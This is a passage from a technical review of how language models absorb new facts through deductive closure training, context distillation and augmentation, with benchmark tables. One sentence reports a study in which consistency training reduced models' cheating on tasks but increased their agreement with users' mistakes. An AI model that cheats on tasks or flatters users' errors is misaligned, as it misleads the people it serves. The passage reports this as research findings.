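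The conditions are demanding. If p* is 0.8, a correct seed has to multiply the chance of a right answer by 1.25. That seems achievable when the model gets a question right 40% of the time, since its accuracy would have to rise to 50%. From 70% it would have to rise to 87.5%, and from 90% it would have to exceed 100%. So the guarantee never covers questions on which the model's accuracy is already above p*. p* is also a minimum over all the seed questions that could have led to q, so if the model usually gets even one of them wrong, p* is low and the required improvement is large.

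The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may well work when they don't hold. The proof also covers only a simplified version of the method, which trains to convergence on an unlimited number of seeds, each with one implication. This version skips the consistency step, so the proof can't show what that step contributes.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more general theory of why models can improve without outside feedback. They argue that several such methods search for a set of answers in which each is easy to predict from the others. They prove that this amounts to penalizing sets of answers that are hard to compress using the pretrained model, and that the guarantee on accuracy gets stronger as the pretrained model more closely approximates the process that produced the true answers. In both theories, the improvement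 comes from better use of what the model learned in pretraining, so neither gives much reason to expect success with facts the model has never seen.

### Checking claims

Akyürek and colleagues ran all their experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion weights. They first tested whether it could label claims about people, places and things from the CREAK dataset as true or false. The model answered directly. In the unsupervised version, it wrote its own seed claims in ten batches of ten, and the researchers removed duplicates.

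| Training | Statements generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, four examples in the prompt | – | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5% |
| The same, without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| The same, with the consistency step and double-check | 313 | 83.7% |

The consistency step clearly helped, since accuracy was 6 points lower without it. It is less clear whether the implications and contradictions helped. Training on the seeds alone produced most of the improvement, and the 3.5 points added by the full method are within the variation between runs (±4.6 for the seeds alone and ±3.0 for the full method, over three runs). Much of the gain may have come from practice at labelling claims.

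A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as Zendaya growing up in the United States and Zendaya growing up in Scotland. Before training, the model labelled both claims true in 34.4% of the pairs. The full method reduced this to 19.2%, and the seeds alone reduced it to 20.4%. Training on contradictions without implications reduced it the most, to 12.0%. So learning from contradictions seems to have made the model more coherent, while the implications added little. All three versions were between 72% and 73% accurate, up from 63.2% before training.

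Starting from 20 labelled claims, plain fine-tuning reached 77.2% accuracy, the full method reached 80.6%, and the full method with the double-check reached 81.7%. These differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Adding the 586 statements from the unsupervised experiment raised accuracy to 84.9%.

Akyürek and colleagues also compared training with reasoning at answer time. For reasoning at answer time, the base model generated implications and contradictions for each of the 1,371 test claims, and a program chose the most probable consistent labels, much as REFLEX does. This method scored 77.7%. For training, they used the same claims without their labels. The model wrote facts related to each claim, then the implications and contradictions of those facts. After the double-check and fine-tuning, it scored 85.5%. This result is encouraging for training, but seeing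 the test claims in advance gave the method an advantage it would not normally have in use.

The related facts alone had brought the model to 84.5% accuracy. Adding their implications and contradictions without a double-check lowered that to 80.3%. The researchers read 100 generated implications and contradictions from the experiment with labelled claims and judged 74 valid. The double-check kept 33 statements, of which 27 were valid. It discarded 47 valid statements to remove 20 invalid ones, which may be a reasonable trade when a model can easily generate more.

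More recent work on unsupervised training suggests that explicit logic plays a limited role. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a fixed set of unlabelled claims and search for the best true and false labels for all of them. Each candidate set of labels gets the score

U = α × (predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where predictability is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability that the model gives to a claim's label when it sees all the other claims with their labels, and α sets how much predictability counts. The model then trains on the labels with the best score that the search finds. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% after this training, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels.

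Removing the penalty for contradictions only moderately worsened results on TruthfulQA. On a task of choosing the better of two replies, the penalty was essential, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that predictability accounts for most of the method's performance, and that logic mainly rules out such degenerate solutions. Deductive closure training has no equivalent of predictability, because it estimates the truth of each statement separately and relies on logic to connect them.

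They also built a task their method was bound to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model could not have learned this preference in pretraining. Such a method can bring out what a model has already learned, but someone has to supply any new information.

A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models various faults, then trained them with seven other methods that teach a model to agree with itself. The training generally made the models less likely to cheat on tasks but more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Much of the improvement appeared even when the models trained on outputs of their own that hadn't been selected for consistency. That fits the CREAK results, where training on the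 model's own seeds accounted for most of the gain.

### Adding new facts

The experiments on MQuAKE are more relevant to propagation. Akyürek and colleagues used its invented edits as seed facts, treated them as true, and tested only the questions that need several facts. Many of these questions combine the edit with something the model already knows, which made the ordinary prompt for implications less than ideal, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that makes the model recall related facts first.

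Its worked example starts from the false claim that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia, then lists five facts about Russia, including that its capital is Moscow and its currency is the ruble. It combines the claim with these facts to produce what Akyürek and colleagues call correlative implications, such as "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow." The model turned each generated statement into a question and answer, and was then trained on the pairs.

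The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly after different numbers of edits. Fine-tuning on continuations trains a model on text that it wrote with the edit in its prompt. MEMIT calculates a direct change to selected weights, and MeLLo stores the edits in an external memory and looks them up as needed.

| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
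| Plain fine-tuning | 0.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 11.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Deductive closure training, ordinary implications | 20.0 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Deductive closure training, correlative implications | 41.7 | 29.4 | 25.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Deductive closure training, both kinds | 30.0 | 35.6 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

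Correlative implications did better than ordinary ones at every number of edits, probably because they connect the edit to more of what the model already knows. The researchers found that 33% of them brought in outside information, compared with 24% of ordinary implications. Only 36% of correlative implications and 30% of ordinary ones followed strictly from the edit, though most of the rest were plausible. For example, when told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model wrote that he was born in Finland.

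The results for small numbers of edits are rather noisy. Each edit came with three test questions, so a run with ten edits had only 30. It isn't clear whether adding ordinary implications to the correlative ones helps, since the combination did better at 20, 100 and 1,000 edits and did worse at 10 and 50.

The decline as edits accumulate is clearer. The best version of the method fell from 41.7% at ten edits to 18.9% at 100 and 15.4% at 1,000. That last result was only 4 points above MeLLo and came from a single run. Zhong and colleagues, who created MQuAKE, found the same kind of decline in every editing method they tested, so it isn't specific to this one. MeLLo, which doesn't change the weights, lost much less than the best versions of deductive closure training. This suggests that many new facts interfere with one another once they are in the weights.

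Errors in MQuAKE explain some of the low scores. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by a different group, examined a widely used set of 3,000 of its items. When 100 of these items were edited together, 14 had an expected answer that conflicted with another item's edit, and with 1,000 the number rose to 265. In another 672 items, every phrasing of the question left out part of the chain. One item was supposed to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings asked about Mohler's own. A perfect method would therefore lose points on the original test. But conflicts in 14 of 100 items are too few to explain why the score with correlative implications fell from 41.7% to 14.2% between ten and 100 edits.

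Plain fine-tuning might have done better than 0.7% with a more carefully tuned learning rate. Akyürek and colleagues used 0.0001 throughout, and Feng and colleagues found that the learning rate matters a lot for drawing inferences from new facts.

This is also not strictly a test of direct answers, because when the model converts a statement into a question, the whole statement becomes the answer. One worked example in the conversion prompt asks for the capital of the country that the actress Priyanka Chopra comes from. Its answer first gives her country, India (the bridge entity), and then the capital, New Delhi. A model that trains on such answers may learn to write out the intermediate step without being asked for a chain of thought.

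### Were the answers in the training text?

A correct answer on MQuAKE could be a consequence that the model wrote out and then memorized in training. The worked examples in the prompts use phrases such as "the head of the country where Stephen Hawking was born", which have the same form as many of the test questions. MQuAKE uses only 37 types of relation, so a handful of implications for each edit could easily include the tested conclusion. Akyürek and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Without that figure, we can conclude from the scores that the method gets more right answers into the weights, but not whether the model learned to work out any that it hadn't written down.

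They do give such a figure for reversals. They used the general prompt from the CREAK experiments because a prompt designed for this test could trivially produce every test answer. They then read a sample of the generated text to see how often the model had reversed the training statement without being told to.

| Order in the training statement | Statements the model reversed itself | Reversed questions correct: plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on continuations | Deductive closure training |
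|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 22% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 48.3% |
| Person, then description | 6% | 3.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Description, then person | 43% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% |

The improvement on parents and children was by far the largest, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On the other two sets, fine-tuning on continuations did better on the reversed questions when the person came first in training.

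Llama answered 48.3% of the reversed questions about parents although it had written out only about 22% of the reversals. If the method only stored reversals, these figures should roughly match. Perhaps training on some reversals taught Llama to make others. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that training on written-out consequences for one group of people helped models draw the same kind of consequence for another. But these parents and children are real celebrities and their families, so Llama may have learned some of the reversed facts in pretraining, and the new training may only have helped it to produce them. Scoring the questions separately, according to whether the reversal appeared in the generated text, would help to settle this.

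The third row has the opposite mismatch. The model wrote out 43% of the reversals but answered only 15.7% of the questions. Each answer is a whole description that must match the expected wording exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters, so some failures may be differences in wording. Still, the model won't necessarily be able to recall a consequence that appears once in the generated text.

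### Conclusions that need two new facts

Akyürek and colleagues have the model list what follows from a seed, but not what follows from those implications. They suggest extending the method to a wider graph of statements. This would be straightforward in principle, but mistakes would accumulate. Roughly a quarter of the implications and contradictions in their sample were invalid, so a chain of three such steps would be sound only about 40% of the time if the errors were independent.

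A more basic limit is that the model sees one seed at a time. Correlative implications combine a new fact with old knowledge, but not with another new fact. If one seed is that Russ is married to Hay and another is that Hay was born in Showing, neither prompt contains enough to conclude that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The model would have to combine the two facts after training, which the fine-tuned models in the spouse experiment could not do in a direct answer. The consistency step doesn't help either, because it checks each seed only against its own implications and contradictions, so two seeds that contradict each other can both end up in the training text.

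Later methods also train on generated implications, but start from longer texts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to list what follows "directly or indirectly" from a whole passage, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the lists. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses that trained generator and trains on up to 30 implications along with the original passage. With a whole passage in the prompt, a model can combine two new facts that appear in it, but facts from separate passages still don't appear together unless someone puts those passages in the same prompt.

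## Can a model be trained to answer without a text as it would with the text in view?

Fine-tuning on a written-out implication treats each word as the only right word at that point. A model with a fact in its prompt produces more information, because the fact shifts the probabilities of many possible next words, including words the model never writes. Context distillation trains a model on those probabilities.

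The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the text in its prompt, and its weights stay fixed. The student doesn't have the text, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. If the teacher can draw an inference because the fact is in its prompt, the student should learn to give the same answer without the text. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two early uses: Askell and colleagues (2021) gave a model the answering style of some example conversations, and Snell and colleagues (2022) taught models detailed task instructions and reasoning steps.

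### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Let c be the text, x the words so far, and w a possible next word. The teacher gives w the probability p(w | c, x), and the student gives it q(w | x). The usual training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w | c, x) × log [p(w | c, x) / q(w | x)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the training program averages the result over the positions in the training text. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise.

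Suppose the text says that the Padma Bridge crosses a river in Bangladesh, and only three words can complete "The Padma Bridge is on the road to". Two of them, Dhaka and Khulna, are cities in Bangladesh. The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the ordinary fine-tuning penalty when the training text completes the sentence with "Dhaka".

| Model | Dhaka | Khulna | Rome | Divergence from teacher | Ordinary penalty |
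|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Student before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| Student that matches the teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Student that prefers Rome to Khulna | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Student almost certain of Dhaka | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The ordinary penalty depends only on the probability of Dhaka, so it is the same for the student that matches the teacher and the one that gives Rome a higher probability than Khulna. It is lowest for the student that is almost certain of Dhaka, but that student gives Khulna almost no probability and diverges from the teacher more than it did before training. The teacher's full set of probabilities (its soft targets) shows the student in one step that Khulna is plausible and Rome isn't.

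Ordinary training could eventually teach the student the same probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence 100 times, it would write Dhaka about 70 times, Khulna 25 times and Rome 5 times, and training on all 100 sentences would push the student towards those proportions. Soft targets mainly reduce the number of examples the student needs. They also don't change the student where the text makes no difference to the next word, because the teacher and student start with the same probabilities there and the divergence is zero, whereas ordinary fine-tuning still changes the weights at those positions.

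The formula doesn't specify which words x to use. A student that matched the teacher after every possible x would give every answer the teacher could give with the text in view. In practice, researchers have to choose a limited set of passages or questions, and the choice matters a lot.

### Inferences about new entities

In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) used distillation to update what a model knows. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They started with a one-sentence definition of an entity, such as a bridge or a television series, and had a model write five short continuations of the definition. They then compared a teacher and a student on these continuations, called the transfer set. The teacher read the definition and the continuation, while the student read only the continuation.

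The penalty covers only the words after the entity's name. Before the name appears, nothing in the sentence shows which entity it is about, so training the student to match the teacher there could change its predictions about unrelated subjects.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested inferences in two ways, both requiring direct answers. In Entity Inferences, a model fills a gap by choosing from a list. For example, it has to choose Australia over Italy or Norway as the country where Cyclone Niran left widespread damage. The definition of Cyclone Niran already mentions Australia. Definitions contain the answer in 92 of the 170 questions, so more than half of this test needs little more than recall. Other questions need a small inference, such as that a family living near a shooting would have "escaped" from the area rather than "brewed".

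The second test, ECBD, uses 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a phrase removed, and only 29 of the phrases appear in the definition. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 31 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The researchers also measured how well the model completed sentences about other entities, to check for side effects.

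The table shows the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. MEND is an editing method that uses additional networks to reshape the fine-tuning update.

| Method | Entity Inferences | Other entities | ECBD perplexity | Perplexity on other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and GPT-3.5's continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% | 28.9 | 26.1 |
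| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Definition in the prompt, no training | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 | 26.1 |

On Entity Inferences, distillation did about as well as fine-tuning on the same continuations and did less damage to answers about other entities. On ECBD, it was clearly the best of the training methods and recovered 5.7 of the 9.1 points the model gained from having the definition in its prompt. The pattern was similar for Llama-2-7B: distillation lowered its perplexity from 8.6 to 7.8 and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2, while fine-tuning on the definition raised it to 9.0.

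GPT-Neo's own continuations worked nearly as well as GPT-3.5's on ECBD, which is surprising given how bad they were. In three continuations about the South Korean girl group NewJeans, the model wrote that the group debuted in 2007, that it debuted in 2012 and that it formed in 2013. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student to repeat these dates. In distillation, the teacher and student both read the dates as part of the text, and the student learns to match what the teacher predicts at each point.

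An ablation supports this explanation. Perplexity still fell to 26.7 when the researchers kept the right definition but took the continuations from other entities, adding only the right name at the front. It rose to 33.6, worse than with no training, when they kept the right continuations but used another entity's definition. Most of the benefit therefore came from the definition, through the teacher's probabilities, and the continuations didn't have to state the tested conclusions.

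The inferences are simple, though. In one ECBD sentence, the cause of the Mosquito Fire is still under "investigation". Knowing that the Mosquito Fire was a wildfire makes that word more likely, but making this inference is much easier than combining two specific facts. The models are also old and small. The method worked less well with false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. After distillation, GPT2-XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 79.3% of cases, compared with 100% after plain fine-tuning.

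### From definitions to documents

Kujanpää and colleagues used the method on whole documents and called it prompt distillation. The model reads a document in its prompt and writes questions and answers about it. The teacher then reads the document, a question and its answer, while the student reads only the question and answer. The student is the same network with an adapter, a set of extra trainable weights. Switching the adapter off turns the student back into the teacher, so only one copy of the model has to fit in memory.

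The test used about 200 documents and 1,000 questions for each of four sources. The model wrote 30 times as many training questions, without access to the test questions. The table shows the share of test questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly. For retrieval, a search program added the seven most relevant passages to the prompt.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
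|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
| Retrieval, no training | 86.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 78.6% |
| Prompt distillation and retrieval | 88.5% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 77.8% |

Distillation nearly matched retrieval, but the test measured recall, since the answer to each question is in a single passage. The model also wrote free-form replies, which another model graded, so the test didn't strictly require direct answers. That matters little for questions that need hardly any reasoning.

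The comparison is more useful as evidence for soft targets. Both trained models learned from the same questions, but the answers for distillation were sampled with more randomness, which makes them more varied and sometimes wrong. The randomness raised distillation's scores and lowered fine-tuning's. When the answers for both methods had little randomness, distillation still led by 4 to 9 percentage points.

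Kujanpää and colleagues also divided the network's scores by two before converting them to probabilities, as Padmanabhan and colleagues had done. This softens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, giving unlikely words more influence on the student. Without this step, the results were one to two points lower.

Distillation didn't prevent forgetting. Llama's average on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after distillation and to 31.9% after fine-tuning. Also training the student to match the original model on general instructions brought the average back to 37.2%.

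They also tested questions from the HotpotQA dataset that need more than one fact. They report that distillation substantially improved answers without retrieval, but that retrieval was a strong alternative. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, most of which was already in the models' training data, so these results are weak evidence that the models combined facts.

### The questions determine what carries over

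The best evidence on inference comes from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026). In its method, the teacher answers questions in which the new fact is only one step. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's. Another model, Gemini 3, writes a background story, which is a short news article about his appointment. The model being trained recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact. The teacher answers the rest with the story in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher, usually without seeing the story.

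As a control, the researchers trained another student with the same stories and penalty, but with questions that asked for the new fact directly. They also varied whether the teacher's replies included written reasoning or only answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on a filtered version of MQuAKE, with 341 invented facts and 756 questions that need inference.

| Training questions | Teacher's replies | Chain of thought in the test? | New facts recalled | Inference questions correct |
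|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers only | No | 99.8% | 36.0% |
| Inference | Answers only | No | 98.6% | 89.0% |
| Direct | Answers only | Yes | 75.5% | 41.8% |
| Inference | Answers only | Yes | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Direct | With reasoning | Yes | 99.4% | 60.8% |
| Inference | With reasoning | Yes | 97.9% | 83.0% |

When answering directly, both students recalled the new facts almost perfectly, but one answered 36.0% of the inference questions correctly and the other 89.0%. Their teachers had the same stories and could have drawn the same inferences. The scores differ because asking a teacher who runs McDonald's never elicits its answer about the slogan of Sterling's company. Context distillation directly transfers only the inferences that the chosen prompts elicit from the teacher. Whether the student learns any others depends on how it generalizes, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

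The 89.0% may also include consequences the model stored during training. It trained on about 30 questions for each fact. For the invented fact that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, these included questions about the capital and official language of his country, both typical MQuAKE subjects. Gao and colleagues also tried the test questions in forms not used in training, and the student that had learned from written reasoning scored 82.8%, almost the same as before. But the answer to a question in a new form can still be a conclusion the model learned in training, so the same doubt remains as with deductive closure training.

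A second test, FictBio, used 38 realistic changes, mostly fictional people taking up real offices. The choice of training questions mattered much less here. In direct answers to questions that need inference, the student trained on inference questions scored 93.8%, the one trained on direct questions 88.7%, and plain fine-tuning 86.5%. Many of these questions describe the new office-holder indirectly, for example as the head of state of a politician's country. The model can identify the country from pretraining and then needs only the new fact.

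FictBio also has 32 questions that need two or three new facts. The model wrote its training questions from one person's biography at a time, so probably few, if any, combined new facts.

| Training | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Distillation, direct questions | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| Distillation, inference questions | 71.9% | 99.0% |

These direct answers are much better than those about Russ and Hay, where models stayed at chance. But the new facts are often linked by a bridge entity the model already knows from pretraining. For example, to say who runs the city where the developer of Android has its headquarters, the model has to combine two invented facts, that Google moved to New York and that New York has a new leader. New York itself is familiar, so the better results fit the earlier evidence that familiar bridges help.

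The gap between 62.5% and 71.9% is only three questions out of 32. A model could also guess some of the answers. One question asks whether the countries led by Sofia Carrasco and Luis Alejandro Castillo share an official language, and a model could guess Spanish from the names alone.

The teacher also can't combine two new facts unless both are in its prompt. Deductive closure training has the same limit.

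### What else the student copies

A student learns whatever the teacher does on the training text, including how it treats the new fact. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements, the score of the student trained on inference questions and written reasoning fell from 83.0% to 4.0% on MQuAKE's inference questions, and its recall of the facts fell from 97.9% to 2.2%. The cause appears to be that the teacher sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to use a fact even if it conflicted with the real world. The student learned to use the fact only when instructed to, and the test included no such instruction.

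Training on answers alone left out these remarks, and bare statements then did less harm, lowering the direct-answer score from 89.0% to 77.0%. But after this training, the student that scored 89.0% with stories and direct answers scored only 43.6% when it could reason in writing first. A chain of thought usually helps a model combine facts, but here it let the student reject them. In one example, the student correctly recalled an invented marriage, described it as fictional, and went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

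This happened much less with Llama 3.1 70B, which writes shorter chains of thought and fell from 84.8% to 78.3%. It didn't happen at all with the realistic changes in FictBio. Many of the facts in MQuAKE are absurd, so it is arguably sensible for a model to reject them while reasoning. Still, a direct-answer test alone can overstate how firmly a model has taken up a new fact.

### Training on the student's own answers

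In all these methods, the student trains on text written by another model or by a copy of itself that can see the source text. When it later answers alone, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the training text itself. It replies without the context, and the teacher, which has the context in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that reply.

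Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, study a version introduced by Ye and colleagues earlier that year. Its penalty reverses the divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(w | x) × log [q(w | x) / p(w | c, x)]

In the Padma Bridge example, the reversed divergence is 0.63 for the untrained student and 0.28 for the student that is almost certain of Dhaka, whereas the original formula gave the untrained student the lower divergence. The reversed formula penalises a student heavily for favouring words to which the teacher assigns low probability, such as Rome, and less for neglecting a plausible alternative, such as Khulna.

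Wang and colleagues used general guidance as the context: instructions for answering medical questions or classifying harmful content, hints for puzzle games, and advice on solving mathematical problems. Their experiments therefore test skill at a task rather than recall of new facts or inference from them. The models could also write out their reasoning, with replies of up to 16,384 tokens in mathematics.

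Their main finding is about giving the student the original context back. If the student has absorbed the context, this should presumably make no difference. The table gives accuracy, or the share of games won, in four of their 14 settings. "Harm" is the share of cases the student got right without the context but wrong with it.

| Model and task | Before training: without / with context | After training: without / with context | Harm |
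|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 60.0% / 73.2% | 74.8% / 65.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5% / 43.0% | 51.8% / 40.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 65.6% / 75.8% | 63.8% / 52.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.8% / 78.9% | 77.4% / 78.4% | 7.1% |

The instructions raised Llama's score on medical questions by 13 points before training but lowered it by more than 9 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this pattern of lower accuracy and a high rate of harm in eight of the 14 settings. This may be because the training penalty constrains only the student's behaviour without the context, so its behaviour with the context can drift.

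The rates of harm for the games are probably inflated. The student attempted each game once, with some randomness in its moves, so it would sometimes win one attempt and lose the next even if nothing had changed. The medical questions had no such randomness, so the 15.7% there is more convincing, although every result comes from a single training run.

Their remedy adds a second penalty, which trains the student to give the same probabilities with the context as it gives without it. On the medical questions, this reduced harm from 15.7% to 1.6% and raised accuracy with the context from 65.3% to 75.3%. Harm fell in 12 of the 14 settings. But the remedy can stop a student from using context that still helps. In a version of FrozenLake with a larger teacher, the student's success with the hints fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

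The same problem could affect a model that has trained on a company's documents and then receives some of them through a search program. The results of Kujanpää and colleagues are fairly reassuring. Retrieved passages improved their distilled Llama model's average score on three of the four sources and lowered it by less than two points on Reddit, although some individual answers may have gone from right to wrong. Gao and colleagues left the story in the student's prompt about a tenth of the time during training. This may help, because the student then also has to match the teacher when it has the text.

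## Does training on inferences drawn in context match having the text in the prompt?

The teacher in context distillation can combine two new facts only if both are in its prompt. If a collection of documents is small, all of it can go in the prompt. The model can then write out what follows from the documents, and a copy without the prompt can train on that text. Two papers from 2025 compared this kind of training with plain fine-tuning and with leaving the documents in the prompt. In both, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the generated text instead of training it to match a teacher's probabilities.

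### The same documents as training text and as a prompt

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as fine-tuning text or as a prompt. They scored answers by the probability the model assigned to them, so the model couldn't reason in writing in either condition.

The simplest dataset has 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appears in ten training examples with different openings, such as "Did you know that". In the test, the model should give a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to "glon are more dangerous than femp". A second dataset has 69 syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model must pick "All troff are yomp" from six statements that link "troff" and "yomp" with "all", "some" or "no", in either order. A third dataset reuses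 the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments, and the model chooses from four names.

The largest dataset describes a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects, in about 2,200 short encyclopedia-like documents. For example, the documents might state that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded). The model should then assign a higher probability to "gruds are rony" than to "gruds are zept". Zept also appears in the documents, as a property of something else, so the model can't pass by recognizing familiar words. The hardest questions are about categories for which the documents state only the larger category they belong to, and the model has to infer everything else from that.

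The last column of the table shows the results when the training text also included inferences that a model drew while the documents were in its prompt. The researchers call this step augmentation.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Much better |
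| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Weakest | Better | Often the best |
| Hierarchy, categories with one stated fact | Weak | Barely better | Still weak |

A score near zero on the celebrities is worse than guessing, which would give 25%. The training text gave the names of some other celebrities both before and after their descriptions, so the model learned to produce those names after a description. After plain fine-tuning, it always favoured them, whatever the description. The score therefore reflects a strong bias towards those names as well as a failure to make the inference.

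Plain fine-tuning did better on reversals in the hierarchy, where it beat chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts helped the model reach the answer by association rather than by reversal. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, it may favour "eagles are a type of bird" partly because other documents mention that eagles have wings. The categories with one stated fact offer few such associations, and these were also the categories where every method struggled.

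Having the text in the prompt is also an imperfect standard. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests with the documents in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Flash was much worse at reversing the celebrity facts in context when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

### Inferences from one sentence or from the whole collection

Lampinen and colleagues used two kinds of augmentation. In local augmentation, the model sees one sentence, rephrases it, and writes statements that follow from it alone. The prompt includes an example of turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In global augmentation, the model sees the entire training collection, followed by one document from it, and writes out all the consequences of that document as explicitly as possible.

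Deductive closure training shows the model one seed at a time, whereas global augmentation puts the whole collection in the prompt so the model can combine facts from different documents. If one document says that gruds are abmes and another says that abmes are rony, the model can write that gruds are rony. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to reread the whole collection for each document, and it works only if the collection fits in a prompt. On the hierarchy, global augmentation generally did slightly better than local augmentation. The main results combine the two.

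Splitting each document into single sentences and training on them separately also consistently improved the results with augmented text, but sometimes made them worse without augmentation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns little from a sentence if the text before it already makes that sentence likely. An augmented document states the same fact several times, so the later statements are easy to predict from the first.

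Training on inferences may work better than having the documents themselves in the prompt partly because the model can write a long chain of inferences about each document during augmentation. When the documents are in the prompt at test time, it has to find the relevant facts among hundreds of documents and combine them without writing anything. On the largest datasets, the prompt also contained only an eighth of the documents. Fine-tuning may also help by making the nonsense words more familiar.

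By the same reasoning, augmentation should fail where the model can't draw the inference even in context. This probably explains the poor results for categories with one stated fact. If the model could barely infer these categories' properties with all the documents in its prompt, it probably wrote few of them correctly into the training text.

A preliminary experiment on procedures shows another way added text can help. The model learned an invented operation on formulas, loosely based on taking a derivative, in which "sin" becomes "meep". With eight training examples, scores improved when each answer began with a sentence identifying the type of formula, but not when the sentence came after the answer. So the sentence may have helped mostly by acting as a short chain of thought that the model wrote during the test, rather than by helping it learn the procedure better. The tests of facts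 didn't allow the model to write.

### Seventy-five pieces of invented news

Nonsense words ensure that the facts are new to the model, but they are unlike anything someone would want to teach it. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) instead uses 75 plausible but invented news items about mathematics, programming, scientific discoveries, records and world events, each with five multiple-choice questions.

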